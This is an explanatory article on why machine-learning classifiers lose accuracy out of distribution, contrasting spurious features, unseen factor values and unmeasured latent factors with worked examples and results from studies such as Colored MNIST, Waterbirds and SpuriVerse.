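# Spurious features and unseen latent factors as causes of out-of-distribution failure in machine learning

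## Three explanations for one drop in accuracy

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and returns a label. An algorithm fits the function to a training set, a collection of inputs whose correct labels people already know. Developers then measure the classifier's accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on examples they kept out of training. High accuracy on those examples shows that the classifier has learned more than the particular examples in the training set, but its accuracy is often lower on data from another hospital, camera or year. Anyone who wants to repair the classifier needs to know why, and can't tell from the lower score alone.

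The training distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and correct label in the setting that produced the training data, and the test distribution does the same for the setting that produced the test data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the input as X and the label as Y, and call any difference between the two distributions a distribution shift. Test data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID) data, and test data for the same task from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. As Yu and colleagues point out, no model could perform well on a test distribution that had nothing in common with the training distribution, so any claim about OOD accuracy requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

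A measured feature is a property that the model can read from its input, such as an object's colour or a column in a table. A latent factor is a property of the world that affects the data but that nobody recorded as a separate variable. Some latent factors appear in the input, such as dim light in a photograph, and others leave no trace there. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of shift on latent factors that produce both an image and its attributes, such as shape, colour or the hospital it came from. Whoever collects the data chooses, knowingly or not, how often each combination of attributes occurs. The paper assumes that only these frequencies change between datasets and that the process that turns attributes into images stays the same.

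An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a camera. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all available environments and looks for the function with the lowest average error. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) write the ERM objective as a sum of losses over every example in every environment, with no extra weight on relations that hold in all of them. A model trained this way can therefore rely on any regularity that lowers the pooled error, including one that will not hold in a new environment.

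Test sets are either real or synthetic. A real test set, which many papers call natural, consists of data that people collected from the world and left unmodified. A synthetic test set consists of data rendered, generated or edited so that chosen factors take chosen values. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction, though its synthetic sets are all modifications of existing images, such as added noise or simulated fog.

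### One classifier, two scores

Suppose a classifier tells circles from squares in photographs, and the two shapes are equally common everywhere. It scores 90% on ID data and 75% on a real test set from somewhere else. The numbers are invented, but the task is close to one that Wiles and colleagues use, in which shape is the label and colour is a nuisance. At least three quite different explanations could account for exactly these scores.

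Explanation 1 is a spurious feature, meaning a measured feature that predicts the label in training through a link that does not hold in the test data. Most circles in the training photographs are red and most squares are blue, so colour matches shape in 90% of the photographs. The model uses only colour, answering "circle" for red and "square" for blue, and is therefore right 90% of the time on ID data. In the new place, colour matches shape in only 75% of photographs, so the model scores 75%. Nothing in the new photographs is unfamiliar, since the training set already had some red squares and blue circles, but these are now more common.

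This also happens outside toy examples. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest radiographs and did well on held-out data, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where a coincidence in the training data no longer held. Newer systems have this problem too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models that link images with text, and treats reliance on backgrounds, co-occurring objects and demographic attributes as a current problem for them.

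Explanation 2 is an unseen factor value, meaning a value of a latent factor that shows in the input but never occurred in training. Here the model uses shape, not colour. Every training photograph was taken in bright light, where the model is right 90% of the time. Half the new photographs are dim, and on those it is right only 60% of the time, so its accuracy on the whole set is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies animals in pictures from certain times of day and then has to work at other times.

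Explanation 3 is an unmeasured latent factor, which affects the right label but cannot be read from the input. Suppose the photographs come from a sorting line and the right label is the bin in which an object belongs. Round objects normally go in the circle bin, but for some batches in the new plant, a standing order swaps the bins, and nothing in the photographs shows this. The model still identifies shape with 90% accuracy in any light, but in a share h of the new cases the right label is the reverse of what the shape suggests.

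The model is right 90% of the time in the unreversed cases, which make up a share 1 − h of the total. In the reversed cases, it is right only when it misreads the shape, which happens 10% of the time, because with two labels the wrong shape then leads to the correct bin. Accuracy is therefore 0.9(1 − h) + 0.1h, or 0.9 − 0.8h. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives h = 0.1875, so a little under one case in five is reversed.

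That calculation assumes that reversals are independent of the model's errors, so the model misreads 10% of shapes among the reversed cases, just as it does among the rest. If the reversals fell only on objects whose shape the model reads correctly, each would turn a right answer into a wrong one, and h = 0.15 would be enough to bring accuracy down to 75%. If they fell first on all the objects it misreads, they would begin by turning wrong answers into right ones, and h would have to be 0.35.

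### What the 75% leaves open

All three explanations predict 90% accuracy on ID data and 75% on the new set, so those two numbers can't distinguish between them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error on a deployment distribution as the error on the training distribution plus a term for the error added by changing distributions. Zhao gives three reasons why this term can be large even for a model with tiny error in training: the new inputs may lie in a region that training did not cover, the labels may follow a different rule, or the model may rely on a shortcut that was predictive only in the source data. These are the same three explanations in a different order, and in the running example the term is 15 points whichever one is correct.

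Even within one explanation, the score does not determine the details. Accuracy is also 75% if a quarter of the test photographs are in dim light and the model scores 30% on those. A mixture of explanations can produce the same score. If one photograph in six is dim (with 60% accuracy, as before), accuracy falls to 85%, and if an invisible order then reverses one label in seven, again independently of the errors, it falls to 75%. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, deliberately planted two faults in one training set for a model that had to recognise three simple shapes. Each shape always appeared at its own horizontal positions, and the training images covered only a few of the forty possible orientations. The resulting model scored 49.9% on balanced test images. That score reflects both the shortcut based on position and the gap in orientations,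 but it does not show how much each contributed.

The 90% accuracy doesn't help distinguish the three explanations any more than the 75% does. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could classify the training images and any ID test images correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. This one had learned location, which the researchers could tell only when they moved the objects and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. Synthetic images that change one factor and keep the others fixed can often separate explanations that a real test set can't.

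The standard names for shifts describe how the data changed, given a choice of input X, but they don't identify what went wrong in the model. Under covariate shift the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Under label shift the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. Under concept shift P(Y | X) itself changes. Dim light is therefore a covariate shift and the swapped bins are a concept shift, but the change in colour can be either, depending on X. If X is the whole photograph, it is a covariate shift, because shape still determines the label and only the frequency of red squares and blue circles has changed. If X is colour, the only thing the model uses, it is a concept shift, because the probability that a red object is a circle has fallen from nine in ten to three in four. *General Quantification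 of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down where training and test inputs do not overlap.

Background knowledge can make some explanations more likely than others before any further testing. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs predominate in computer vision because people label different images consistently, whereas in tabular data missing variables and hidden confounders often change the relation between input and label. Taori and colleagues chose real test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and they cite evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a later replication of its test set. If a person can find the right label from the picture alone on both test sets,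 a variable missing from the picture cannot explain much of a model's drop in accuracy. The sorting line is therefore an unusual case for vision, though something like it would be the first explanation to suspect with a census table.

In practice, several explanations for a drop in accuracy often remain possible. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on external data than on internal data in all six studies it covered. In one of them, specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on a cohort of older trauma patients, while sensitivity hardly changed. The review suggests anatomical changes with age or poorer scans as possible reasons but does not decide between them. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer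 patch classification* reports a fall in AUC (a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.85 to 0.74 at an unseen institution. The new slides were produced with a different scanner and staining protocol, which would be an unseen factor value, and labeled under a different annotation protocol, which could change the right label for the same image. The study concludes that it cannot separate the effects of these factors because it has only one external test set.

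It is also possible that part of the drop is not due to any shift. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a system that screens photographs of the retina for fifteen diseases, and reports internal AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 but 64.7% accuracy in a small clinical trial. AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. But the researchers expect the overlap of patients between the training set and the internal test set to matter most. When they kept each patient's images in a single set, an average of the model's F1 scores (which combine missed cases with false alarms) fell from 0.931 to 0.623 without any change of clinic. The running example assumes that the 90% ID score is not inflated, but real ID scores need to be checked.

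### Why the cause matters

If the model relies on colour, the remedy is to add red squares and blue circles to the training set until colour no longer predicts shape. Adding dim photographs with the old mix of colours would leave colour just as predictive of shape in training, and the model would still score 75% in the new place. If the problem is dim light, the training set needs dim photographs, and recolouring the objects in bright photographs would not raise the 60% accuracy on dim ones. If an order that the photographs don't show swaps the bins, neither kind of photograph will help. Even a model that identified shape perfectly would be right in only 81.25% of the new cases, because 18.75% of the labels are reversed. If the model were also told when the order is in force, it could recover its 90% accuracy by flipping its answer in those cases.

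Researchers disagree about how closely methods correspond to causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that reweighting the data or aligning the two distributions can often partly address covariate and label shift, but that such techniques guarantee nothing once P(Y | X) has changed. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models, and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. When an attribute was correlated with the label, the most consistent gains came from using a network that learns to change that attribute in images. When some values of an attribute were rare, pretraining on ImageNet worked best, but both techniques helped in both settings. A method can therefore help even when the cause of the drop is unknown, though it is harder to decide what data to collect without knowing the cause.

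The clearest evidence on that decision comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which uses US census data to predict whether a person has a job. Cai and colleagues created the shifts deliberately, so they knew the cause of each one. A model trained on West Virginia data without information about education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no new training examples from Maryland. Cai and colleagues note that adding a column to a dataset often costs less than running a new survey.

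Age explained the drop in two further cases. In the first, a model trained only on people aged 25 and under was 66% accurate on the general population, and training a new model on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second, the training data included older people but too few of them, and accuracy was 69%. Cai and colleagues reweighted the existing examples to match the general population, without collecting more data, and accuracy rose to 80%.

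## Features that predict the label only in the training data

Blaming a drop in accuracy on a spurious feature, as in Explanation 1, involves three claims: that the feature correlates with the label in the training data, that the model uses it, and that using it makes the model less accurate on the test data. People often conflate these claims, even though a model can ignore a feature that correlates with the label, or use one without becoming less accurate on the test data.

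The claims need different evidence. Counting labelled training examples is enough to establish the correlation. Showing that a model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as recolouring an object to see whether the answer changes. Showing that using the feature does harm requires a comparison, on the test data, with a model that doesn't use it. A drop from ID accuracy is not enough to show harm. In the running example, the model that relies on colour loses 15 points, falling to 75%, but it would still be the better choice in the new place if the only alternative were a shape detector that was right 70% of the time everywhere.

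### Colored MNIST

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label at random in 25% of the images. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, with the mismatches chosen at random.

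A classifier that identified every shape perfectly would be 75% accurate in all three environments, because a quarter of the labels do not match the shape. A classifier that used only colour would be 80% and 90% accurate in the two training environments, and 85% accurate on the pooled data that ERM uses. Adding shape to colour does not improve training accuracy, because when the two disagree, colour is right more often (0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all pooled images) than shape (0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%). The most accurate classifier on the training data therefore always follows colour. In the test environment, colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time, so this classifier is 10% accurate, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

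| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape reader (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Colour reader (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Network trained with invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The ERM network behaves much like a classifier that reads only colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% available from colour, probably because it memorised some individual images. Its test accuracy is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it must make some use of shape. A classifier that followed shape instead of colour in a random one in nine of the cases where they disagree would score about 17%. When an ERM network is trained on grey images, the drop in accuracy almost disappears, which is evidence that colour causes the harm.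 The network trained on coloured images is more accurate than the grey-image network in training but less accurate in testing, and comparisons of many models can reveal this kind of reversal.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model if the best way to predict the label from its internal features differs between training environments. IRM penalises a model that relies on colour because colour is a more reliable predictor in one environment than in the other. If colour had agreed with the label equally often in both, the penalty would not have favoured shape over colour.

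*Fishr* (2021), which proposes another training method, treats 75% as the ideal test accuracy on this task, the score of a classifier that uses only shape. A classifier that reversed the relationship between colour and label seen in training would get 90%. Relying on shape alone is ideal only if we don't know how colour will relate to the label in the next environment.

Whether a feature such as colour is spurious depends on which environments are considered. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the coloured-digit task in which colour, and not the digit, keeps a fixed relation to the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) formally defines spurious features relative to the set of all environments that might come up. Invariant features are those used by the classifier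 whose error in its worst environment is lowest, and all other features are spurious. Adding an environment to the set can therefore change a feature's status.

### Why models use colour when shape is enough

ERM uses colour in Colored MNIST because colour carries information about the label that shape lacks. But models also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks so easy that the usual explanations don't apply. In these tasks, shape fully determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, has its own coordinate in the input, and is unrelated to the details of the shape once the label is known.

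Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, a shape score x and a colour c. The colour and the label y are each +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of ux + vc, so v measures how much it uses colour. Its margin on an example is y(ux + vc), which is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier minimises u² + v² while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches this classifier if training on separable data continues forever.

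In the simplest case, x equals y. With weight u on x and weight v on colour, examples whose colour agrees with the label have margin u + v, and those whose colour disagrees have margin u − v. Both margins must be at least 1, and the solution with the smallest norm is u = 1 and v = 0. Even if colour agreed with the label in 99% of the examples, the max-margin classifier would give it zero weight, so correlation with the label is not enough to explain why a classifier uses a feature.

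Unlike this simple case, real data includes some images that are harder to classify than others. In experiments on digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more training examples. They do not explain why, but suspect that larger samples include more of the rare, hard cases. Examples whose colour agrees with the label form a large majority, so they will tend to include more hard cases than the minority, even if the shapes in both groups come from the same distribution. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting gap in required weights a geometric skew.

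Suppose the hardest majority example has a shape score of only 0.2 in the right direction, while the hardest minority example has a score of 1 (these numbers are invented). A classifier that used shape alone would need a weight of u = 5 to give the harder example a margin of 1. If it also uses colour, with weight v, it needs 0.2u + v ≥ 1 for the majority and u − v ≥ 1 for the minority. The solution with the smallest u² + v² is u = 5/3 and v = 2/3, which reduces that sum from 25 to about 3.2, so the max-margin classifier uses colour. If the colour of the hard majority example then reverses, its margin becomes 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and it is misclassified, as is any other example with a shape score below 0.4 whose colour reverses in the same way.

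Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on v for the general case. The bounds depend on r, the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by shape alone divided by the size needed to fit all the data by shape alone. In the informal version of their theorem, v lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. Here r = 1/5, so the bounds are about 0.11 and 4. These are loose but consistent with 2/3, and the bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority shrinks to nothing, r falls towards 0 and v must be at least about 1, so reversing the colour subtracts about 2 from a margin of about 1. As the two groups become equally hard to fit, r approaches 1 and v must approach 0.

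A max-margin classifier depends only on where the training points lie, not on how often each occurs or how long training lasts, so it isolates this mechanism. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to digits with an added colour coordinate, raising the agreement between colour and label from 50% to 100%, and tested them with every colour reversed. Test accuracy fell as the agreement in training rose.

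Nagarajan and colleagues' results for neural networks also fit the geometric account. In one experiment, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR10 images and matched them to the class in half the training set. Accuracy fell by about 10 points or more when the correlation changed. In another, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few a greenish one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least about 20 points when all the test images were greenish. They attribute this to a correlation that nobody would notice by eye, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. These experiments do not isolate the effect of geometry, because a second mechanism can also affect networks trained by gradient descent.

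That mechanism, statistical skew, arises even when x equals y. The max-margin classifier ignores colour in that case, but real training stops after a finite time. Suppose colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, the weights start at zero, and the loss on an example is e to the power of minus its margin. Every example then starts with the same loss and contributes equally to the gradient. The gradient initially has size 1 for u, the weight on x, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for v, the weight on colour. With p = 0.9, v starts growing at 0.8 times the rate of u.

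The majority examples soon have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, which gives the minority more influence, but the minority's contribution is shrinking too. Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly, finding that after training time t, u + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and u − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), where u is the weight on shape and v is the weight on colour. With p = 0.9, the ratio v/u is 0.46 at t = 10, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio falls because the weight on colour levels off at about 1.1 while the weight on shape keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

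In this simple case u is always larger than v, so reversing the colour never changes the answer, and the model stays accurate even though it uses a spurious feature. The reversal can cause errors only if something else also changes, such as a test example having a weaker shape score or a colour signal stronger than any in training.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the added feature matching the label and one with it mismatched. This control set has neither statistical nor geometric skew. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplicating a point doesn't move it, so the geometry stayed the same, and any extra reliance on the feature had to come from the frequencies. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the feature, on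 both digits and CIFAR10. Nagarajan and colleagues also show theoretically that linear models on these easy tasks don't rely on the feature when both skews are absent. They expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in many other ways.

How much a classifier relies on a feature also depends on the feature's scale. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers fitted to the internal representation of a trained network. They rewrite the max-margin objective to show that the penalty for using a direction in the representation is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it, so a direction with 100 times the variance incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that all directions have equal variance.

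In the Waterbirds image dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 points, although nobody had specified the background as the spurious feature. Whitening had no significant effect on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The spurious feature there is the presence of negation words, which are more common in contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not correspond to a high-variance direction, and that a classifier may need them to do the task.

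### Context that sometimes helps

Backgrounds can also help people recognise objects. A blurred white shape on a desk, for example, is probably a keyboard. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether models can ignore a background when it is irrelevant and use it when the object is unclear. They pasted objects from ten classes onto either coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes, and gave each class a usual background. With coloured backgrounds, objects appeared on their usual colour 100% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. With scenes, the figures were 90% and 70%.

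Ying and colleagues trained 170 models on each of two datasets, one with coloured backgrounds and one with scenes, using ERM and several methods meant to discourage reliance on spurious features. They used one test set with clear objects on random backgrounds, and another with the usual backgrounds but objects corrupted by effects such as blur, fog and noise. Models that did better on one test set tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for scenes. With coloured backgrounds, ERM scored 29.1% on random backgrounds and 95.2% on corrupted objects, while Fish, the best of the existing alternatives, scored 41.1% and 92.7%.

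This is a hard case for any definition that treats "spurious" as a property of the feature. The training data and the model are the same in both tests, and only the test data determine whether relying on the background is a mistake. Correlation shift, which measures the change in the link between background and label, is a property of a pair of datasets. A developer who removes all reliance on backgrounds because of the first test set will therefore get worse results on the second.

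This trade-off is not inevitable. Ying and colleagues also trained models on two extra kinds of image: objects on random backgrounds, and backgrounds alone, which the models had to classify as backgrounds. With scenes, these models beat ERM by 1.5 points on random backgrounds and 1.9 on corrupted objects. Ying and colleagues also altered ten trained ERM models by shrinking the part of the representation that encodes the background and refitting the final layer. Accuracy with scenes rose by 0.35 points on random backgrounds and fell by 0.92 on corrupted objects. The directions of these changes support their account, but the changes are very small next to the differences between training methods.

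### Vision-language models

Large models that answer questions about images learn from web-scale collections, and nobody can list every correlation those contain. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for spurious features in 11,225 errors that GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out the errors that a spurious feature might explain, which left 194. For example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining.

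For each of the 194 cases, they generated ten images with the suspect feature and ten without it, all with the same question and correct answer. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present. The remaining 124 cases make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. The comparison is good evidence that the feature affects the answer, but 30 points is a difference of only three images out of ten, so some cases may have passed by luck. It also doesn't show that the feature correlated with the wrong answer in training. Such a correlation is especially uncertain for the 37% of cases in which the model seems to have answered about the most prominent object instead of the one in the question.

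Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None scored above 37.9% on the original 124 images, where guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's score on the original images overstates its problem, because the researchers chose those images from its errors. It scored 15.3% on them but 47.0% on the generated images with the feature present, where the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%.

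They then fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. Training on the generated images raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on original images with correlations it had not trained on from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 35.2% to 78.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions had much less effect, so the gain did not come from extra training on question answering. But training on the generated images also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain.

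Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for some of their accuracy. But the models may have learned only to distrust obvious answers, which were usually wrong in the fine-tuning images. That would make them more accurate on new cases of the same kind and less accurate on ordinary questions. Their accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

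### Sentence structure in language models

In text, a spurious feature can be as abstract as the order of the parts of speech. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts derived from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested whether the models could complete the same facts when written in the template for another kind of fact.

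The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual template and 40% in a borrowed one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51% in the smaller models, so size did not help. When key words in the usual template were replaced with their opposites, the largest model still scored 93%, though this changed the prompt's meaning. With random words in the same template, its accuracy was only 13%. The template could therefore outweigh the meaning of a fluent sentence, but it was not enough by itself to keep accuracy high.

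This experiment supports all three claims about a spurious feature. Shaib and colleagues created the correlation, changed the template while keeping the fact, and measured the loss. The case is extreme because no training example broke the link between template and kind of fact, so there was no minority group in the linear theory's terms.

Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence from models they did not fine-tune. They could not observe which templates these models had learned to associate with which inputs, so they counted a template as in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. When they reworded the templates using synonyms, accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Some of this gap is expected whatever caused the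 original errors, since a model should do better on rewordings of prompts it got right than on rewordings of prompts it got wrong. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the data in question, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

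## Visible factors whose values never appeared in training

A spurious feature causes errors when a model learns a rule that holds in the training data but fails in the test data. An unseen factor value, such as the dim light in Explanation 2, can lower accuracy even if the model has learned no such rule, because nothing in training determined how the model would respond to that value.

Suppose a classifier measures the contrast at an object's corners (the numbers are invented). In bright light, squares score 0.8 and circles 0.2, and the classifier answers "square" above 0.5. Halving the light halves the contrast, so squares score 0.4, circles score 0.1, and the classifier calls everything a circle. Accuracy falls to 50%, although brightness never predicted shape and the classifier used only shape. A second classifier that divided the contrast by the photograph's overall brightness would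 be right in both kinds of light. But both classifiers give the same answers on bright photographs, so we can't tell them apart by their ID accuracy.

A rare value, unlike an unseen one, occurs in training, but much less often than in the test data. If the training set has a few dim photographs, developers can give them more weight, but reweighting can't help if there are none. In the census experiments of Cai and colleagues, reweighting made up for a shortage of older people, but the model trained only on people aged 25 and under needed new examples.

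In an unseen combination, each value occurs in training but the two never occur together. Suppose the training photographs show circles in both bright and dim light, but squares only in bright light. A square in dim light is then an unseen combination. Every dim training photograph shows a circle, so the model may learn to answer "circle" whenever the light is dim. An unseen combination can therefore mislead a model in the same way as a spurious feature, whereas a value that never occurred can't, because no training example connects it to any label.

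Papers use different names for these cases. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) call it a "marginal spurious correlation" when a model uses an irrelevant feature and the training data lack some of its values, even if the feature doesn't correlate with the label. They call it a "conditional spurious correlation" when the feature's link to the label changes between training and test. They trained six networks to classify faces as male or female. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8% when the training faces had only black or blond hair and the test faces had only brown or grey hair. It fell from 99.1% to 28.3% when hair colour was linked to gender in training and that link changed in the test set. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks must have learned something that was wrong for the test set. A missing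 value alone gives no particular reason to expect accuracy below chance.

### Attributes and the images they produce

In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, latent factors z produce both an image x and its attributes y¹ to yᴷ, one of which is the label. The probability of an image together with its attributes is then a product of two terms:

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) × p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first term is the frequency of each combination of attributes. The second is the generator, the probability of each image given the attributes, averaged over z. By assumption, only the first term differs between training and test data.

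With one nuisance attribute a, such as colour, the overall probability of a label is the sum over a of p(label | a) p(a), where each term is the probability of one combination of label and attribute. A shift can change either factor, sometimes without changing the sum, as when half the objects are circles in both datasets. Wiles and colleagues use a test set in which all combinations are equally common, and define three ways training data can differ from it.

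| Shift | Factor that differs from the test set | Methods with the most consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | p(label given a) | A network that learns to change the attribute in images |
| Low-data drift | p(a), which is very small in training for some values | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | p(a), which is zero in training for some values | Pretraining on ImageNet; random crops and colour changes |

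If an attribute value a never occurs in training, p(label | a) is undefined there, so we can't say whether the link between that value and the label has changed. The definition of unseen data shift also requires at least two values of the attribute in training, which gives a model some chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter. Training photographs taken only in bright light would not meet this condition.

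In 2021 Wiles and colleagues compared the 19 methods on six datasets. They describe four of the datasets (dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D) as simpler and synthetic, although MPI3D consists of photographs of objects on a robotic arm. The other two are Camelyon17, which has tissue images from five hospitals, and iWildCam, which has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. To create unseen values, they withheld from training every blue shape in dSprites, whole hospitals in Camelyon17 and whole camera locations in iWildCam.

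The best method for unseen values varied by dataset. Pretraining worked best on the four simpler datasets. On Camelyon17, the best methods were augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and a method that penalises internal features that reveal which hospital an image came from. On iWildCam, two network architectures gave the best results. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17, perhaps because colour helps to identify tumours. Wiles and colleagues suggest that an augmentation helps when it imitates a real variation in the data, and otherwise may waste some of the model's capacity.

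Results also depended on which attribute was the label. When the task on dSprites was to name the shape and one colour was missing from training, performance varied between methods. When the task was to name the colour and some shapes were missing, all 19 methods were almost perfect. A network can identify colour from almost any pixel of the object, whatever its outline. Knowing that a value was missing from training therefore does little to predict performance unless one also knows how that factor affects the evidence for the label.

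These are old results from small models, the largest with about 86 million parameters. Pretraining also complicates the meaning of "unseen", since ImageNet contains many blue objects. In a larger follow-up, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 26 algorithms and over 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test distributions. Simple augmentation did best overall, and several shifts together usually lowered accuracy more than a single shift. Models that were more robust to one kind of shift also tended to be more robust to others. If so, the fact that a remedy works is weak evidence about what caused the failure.

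### Between, beyond and recombined

An unseen value can lie between familiar values or beyond them. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested both cases, along with new combinations of familiar values. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to estimate the factors that produced an image, such as an object's size, colour and position. They withheld values at intervals within each factor's range to test interpolation, the highest values to test extrapolation, and some combinations, while keeping every individual value in training, to test composition. Each training set contained about 30% of the images, and a random split of the same kind served as the in-distribution comparison.

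They scored models by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the factor's variance. A perfect model scores 100 on the scale below. A model that always gave the factor's overall average would score 0 on the full dataset, and a score can be negative. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, without pretraining:

| Dataset | Random split | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
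|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered rooms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| CelebGlow (generated faces) | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 92.7 | 56.5 | 82.1 | 56.9 |
| MPI3D (robotic arm) | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

The random score for dSprites is below 100 partly because different rotations of a square can give the same image. The other random scores are nearly perfect, so they don't indicate the losses in the columns to their right. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because its floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network must first find the end of the arm.

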